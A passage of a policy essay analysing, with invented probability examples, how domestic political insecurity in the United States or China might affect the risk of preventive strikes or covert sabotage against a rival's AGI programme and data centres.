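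Fear of the rival's AGI could matter much more to a leader than the hope of a rally. Suppose an insecure leader has a 30 per cent chance of keeping office without a strike, 50 per cent after a successful one and 5 per cent after a failed one. Striking improves the leader's chance of keeping office only if the strike is more than 56 per cent likely to succeed (0.25/0.45). If the leader expects the rival's AGI to bring down the regime, so that the chance of keeping office without a strike is only 10 per cent, that threshold falls to 11 per cent (0.05/0.45).

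The table adds a secure leader, who has an 85 per cent chance of keeping office without a strike, 95 per cent after a successful strike and 5 per cent after a failed one. All the numbers are invented.

| | Chance of success needed if AGI poses no threat to the regime | Chance needed if doing nothing leaves a 10 per cent chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure leader | 56% | 11% |
| Secure leader | 89% | 6% |

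Insecurity makes a large difference in the middle column and very little in the last, because a leader who is completely convinced that the rival's AGI would be fatal has reason to strike however secure they were before. Burdette and Demelash can therefore explain the most dangerous cases even though their four variables leave out domestic politics.

But secure leaders may fear a rival's AGI less than insecure ones do. A leader with a firm hold on power might expect a 60 per cent chance of keeping office if a rival built AGI. That leader would need a 61 per cent chance of success to justify a strike, against 11 per cent for the leader of a fragile regime. Insecurity at home could therefore raise the risk of a strike mainly by making the rival's AGI look more threatening.

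To succeed, the attacker has to cripple the programme and avoid a ruinous war. If an open strike has a 90 per cent chance of the first and a 60 per cent chance of the second, its chance of success is 54 per cent, which is just too low for the insecure leader who does not fear AGI. The benefit may also be temporary. If the rival could rebuild within a year or two, a successful strike might give the frightened leader only a 20 per cent chance of survival instead of 50. The required chance of success would then rise from 11 to 33 per cent.

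A leader would also lose more than office in a nuclear war. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that a leader values staying in office at 100, a safe retirement at 60 and death or prison at 0. If half of all failed strikes led to nuclear war, an insecure leader who could otherwise retire safely would need an 84 per cent chance of success to justify a strike, compared with 56 per cent if there were no risk of nuclear war. A leader who expected prison or death after losing power would need only 58 per cent. If this reasoning is right, the threat of nuclear retaliation is least effective against leaders who fear forcible removal, the group Chiozza and Goemans found most likely to start conflicts.

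### Unrest caused by AI

AI could itself make leaders insecure. In a chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Brundage forecasts that AI will be able to do most economically valuable computer-based tasks by 2027. If employers replaced large numbers of workers with AI, protests might grow just as governments became more worried about a rival's progress. CNAS lists political effects among the ways AGI could change the balance of power, and recommends programmes to cushion the effects on society and prevent a loss of cohesion.

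Striking the rival's data centres would not bring back jobs that companies at home had automated, and the job losses would outlast the short distraction a strike might provide. A leader could also blame a foreign country without using force. Capelouto (2026), in *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash*, describes China as an "all-purpose bogeyman" in American arguments against slowing down. A president could tell unemployed workers that the country must keep automating because China will.

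Unrest could instead give both governments a reason to slow down together. Suppose a government would gain 15 from slowing down, because unrest would fall, but would lose 10 in growth if its rival slowed down too and 40 if the rival raced ahead. It would then gain 5 from a joint agreement but lose 25 by acting alone. China's border settlements followed a similar logic, because the party gave up disputed land to get help with a more urgent problem at home. An agreement on AI would be harder to verify than a border, but according to CNAS, the Chinese and American leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 and told their representatives to set up a channel for further talks.

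A successful strike might achieve the same thing by force, since a government that had crippled its rival's programme could slow its own without falling behind. This is probably the strongest link between AI unrest and a preventive strike. It holds only if the leader is willing to restrain AI companies at home after the strike, when those companies would be promising even greater profits.

### China as the insecure attacker

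China would be attacking a rival that is ahead of it in AI. In testimony to a congressional committee in April 2026, Chan said that China's best models lagged American ones by several months or more. He added that four American companies planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, planned to spend just over $53 billion in three years. A Chinese attack would therefore most likely aim to prevent an American monopoly. Burdette and Demelash consider an attack of that kind less likely than one to preserve a monopoly.

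Chinese leaders may also expect less from AGI. CNAS finds that AGI is moving up the government's priorities but does not guide Chinese AI researchers as it does those in Silicon Valley. IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an analysis of the sabotage proposal, notes that influential people in China are more often sceptical that large language models will lead to superintelligence. It also says that China will probably follow American progress closely, and that American companies probably could not keep their technical work secret. A dramatic American success could therefore quickly raise Chinese leaders' expectations.

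A deep recession in China could raise or lower the risk of a strike. It would leave less money for chips and data centres, so the American lead would grow and Chinese leaders would have more reason to fear it. This motive is preventive, though its cause is domestic. A recession would also make leaders quicker to see hostile intent. Fravel found that China has usually fought to stop rivals from exploiting its weakness, and new American limits on chip exports during a slump could look like exploitation. But a Chinese leader who feared unrest would need foreign trade and calm borders, as Deng did after 1989.

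Covert sabotage may be more useful to a Chinese leader than to an American one. An American president has to impress millions of voters, who cannot reward an operation they know nothing about. The few dozen officials who could remove a Chinese leader can learn of such an operation in a private briefing, so a success might persuade them that the leader is competent.

Domestic weakness in China would most likely lead to more public threats against American technology policy and a somewhat higher risk of sabotage. But nothing in China's record since 1949 suggests that domestic trouble alone would lead it to bomb data centres in the United States.

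### The United States as the insecure attacker

The United States could strike for reasons that don't depend on the president's popularity. Because it is ahead, it might strike to keep a monopoly on AGI, which Burdette and Demelash consider the more likely kind of attack. It might also strike after a surprise Chinese breakthrough, the possibility that concerned Stokes.

Trump has little to gain politically from such a strike. If he already has a 90 per cent chance of serving out his final term, even a complete success could raise that chance by no more than 10 percentage points. A rally in public support is also doubtful after the unpopular war with Iran.

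The evidence on legacy is as ambiguous here as for other conflicts. A president who thought history would blame him for letting China win the AI race might take a great risk to prevent it. He could instead seek credit for an AI agreement with China, which the channel for talks makes feasible.

Instability might increase the danger more by weakening the checks on a president than by giving him a motive to strike. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes RAND exercises in which participants considered how the United States should respond to AGI. Those who thought the first state to develop it would gain a lasting advantage favoured a more aggressive response, which would require bypassing the government's usual procedures. They were reacting to a lack of time, not to a president's unpopularity, but a president already at odds with Congress would have an additional reason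 to exclude it from the decision.

Congress's control over funding is a much weaker safeguard against a war with China than against one with a minor enemy, because a single night of bombing could start a nuclear crisis before Congress could cut off funding. Cyber sabotage would be even easier to begin without a public debate. Evidence from the United States that presidents in trouble prefer small operations to large ones suggests they would favour sabotage, though an operation that is never confirmed would not win them votes.

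### China as the divided target

If China's leadership instead split while the United States was considering a strike, American officials might expect the distracted government to respond slowly. Blainey thought domestic turmoil gave a state's neighbours this kind of opportunity.

Turmoil in China would probably reduce the American motive to strike, though, because a government fighting for survival would have less money and attention for AGI. The United States would have less reason to bomb a programme that was already falling behind. But if Chinese factions were fighting over an advanced system, and the United States could not tell which one controlled it or what that faction meant to do, American leaders might fear the system more than if China were united.

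The Chinese response could also be more violent. The party fought India in 1962 partly to show that it was not easy to bully. A leader whose colleagues were waiting for a mistake could hardly ignore an open attack on Chinese soil. The attack would provide the real foreign enemy that Levy thought useful to embattled regimes. It might keep in power the leader it was expected to catch off guard, if the party still had the basic unity that Coser's theory requires.

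A secret cyberattack would make it easier for China to show restraint. A weak Chinese leader might prefer to call the damage an accident, because admitting to sabotage would reveal a failure to protect the programme. American planners who understood this might find sabotage more tempting during a crisis in China, but they could not be sure that Chinese officials would keep the secret, since any who opposed the leader would have good reason to expose it.

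### The United States as the divided target

China's behaviour after the Capitol attack gives little reason to think that ordinary political division in the United States would invite a strike, though American officials worry that such division emboldens rivals. China may also have less risky ways than a strike to exploit American division over AI.

Many Americans oppose new data centres, which gives foreign propagandists an existing dispute to exploit. FDD's *China-Linked Technology Companies Target U.S. AI Companies and Data Centers* (2026) cites an OpenAI report on covert influence operations that tried to manipulate the American debate about AI on Beijing's behalf. The Washington Times (2026) reported that Tom Cotton, the Republican chairman of the Senate intelligence committee, had asked for a federal investigation into a similar campaign against data centres. Capelouto calls it far-fetched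 that China is meaningfully driving the opposition, which is compatible with these reports because propagandists can join a dispute without having much effect on it.

If domestic opposition slowed the construction of American data centres, China would gain time without attacking anything. An open strike could reverse the slowdown. An attack on American soil would probably harden opinion against China, even among people who had opposed the data centre, and the government could accuse anyone who still objected of helping the enemy. A Chinese leader who wanted to delay American AI would therefore usually do better to wait while Americans remained divided over data centres.

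A strike is more plausible as part of a war that had begun for another reason. Lin (2026), in testimony to a congressional commission, cites an American intelligence assessment that if the United States intervened in a war over Taiwan, Chinese cyberattacks would probably cause "significant but recoverable" disruption to American transport. Planners who were already attacking ports and railways could also attack data centres, as Iran did in the Gulf. In that case, American division would matter mainly by affecting the decision to fight over Taiwan.

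If authority in Washington broke down completely, however, China might see a brief chance to sabotage American AI while nobody could agree on a response. But it would also have a strong reason not to provoke a nuclear-armed state whose chain of command was uncertain.

### Misread signals and weaker checks

Public discussion of a strike can itself cause alarm. A commentary on the Chinese-language news site 华侨网, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026), acknowledged that Stokes's report was not government policy but said that discussing strikes openly would poison the atmosphere. It quoted William Hartung, an American arms analyst, calling the idea extremely reckless. If the American government held the exercise that Stokes recommends, Chinese intelligence would have to decide whether it was a precaution or a rehearsal for a strike. Political turmoil in Washington would make the more frightening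 interpretation easier to believe, as it did in January 2021, when General Milley had to reassure his Chinese counterpart.

In her chapter of Kreps et al., Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the one before AGI, when neither side knows how far the other has got. She suggests a faster, more open race could shorten that period and make miscalculation less likely. Brundage disagrees, arguing that speed encourages companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Secrecy also lets an insecure leader exaggerate a rival's progress at home, and a faster race leaves less time for anyone to check the claim.

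Investigators may also mistake accidents for sabotage. Suppose a country's AI data centres have 100 serious failures, two of them caused by sabotage. If investigators identify 90 per cent of sabotage but also blame sabotage for 10 per cent of accidents, they will report sabotage in about 12 cases, and only about one in six of those reports will be right. A secure government can wait for better evidence, but a leader whose AI programme has just failed in public may prefer to believe a report of sabotage, because a foreign attack would excuse the failure.

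Whether that belief leads to a strike depends partly on the leader's advisers. Argentina's junta decided to invade the Falklands with little outside advice. The generals who remain after Xi's dismissals may be slow to contradict him. An American president can replace cabinet members who disagree, and the participants in Predd and colleagues' exercises were prepared to bypass normal procedures even without a political crisis. A direct channel between the two governments would let the accused state deny responsibility and offer evidence, but an insecure leader might still find it more useful to maintain the accusation than to accept the denial.
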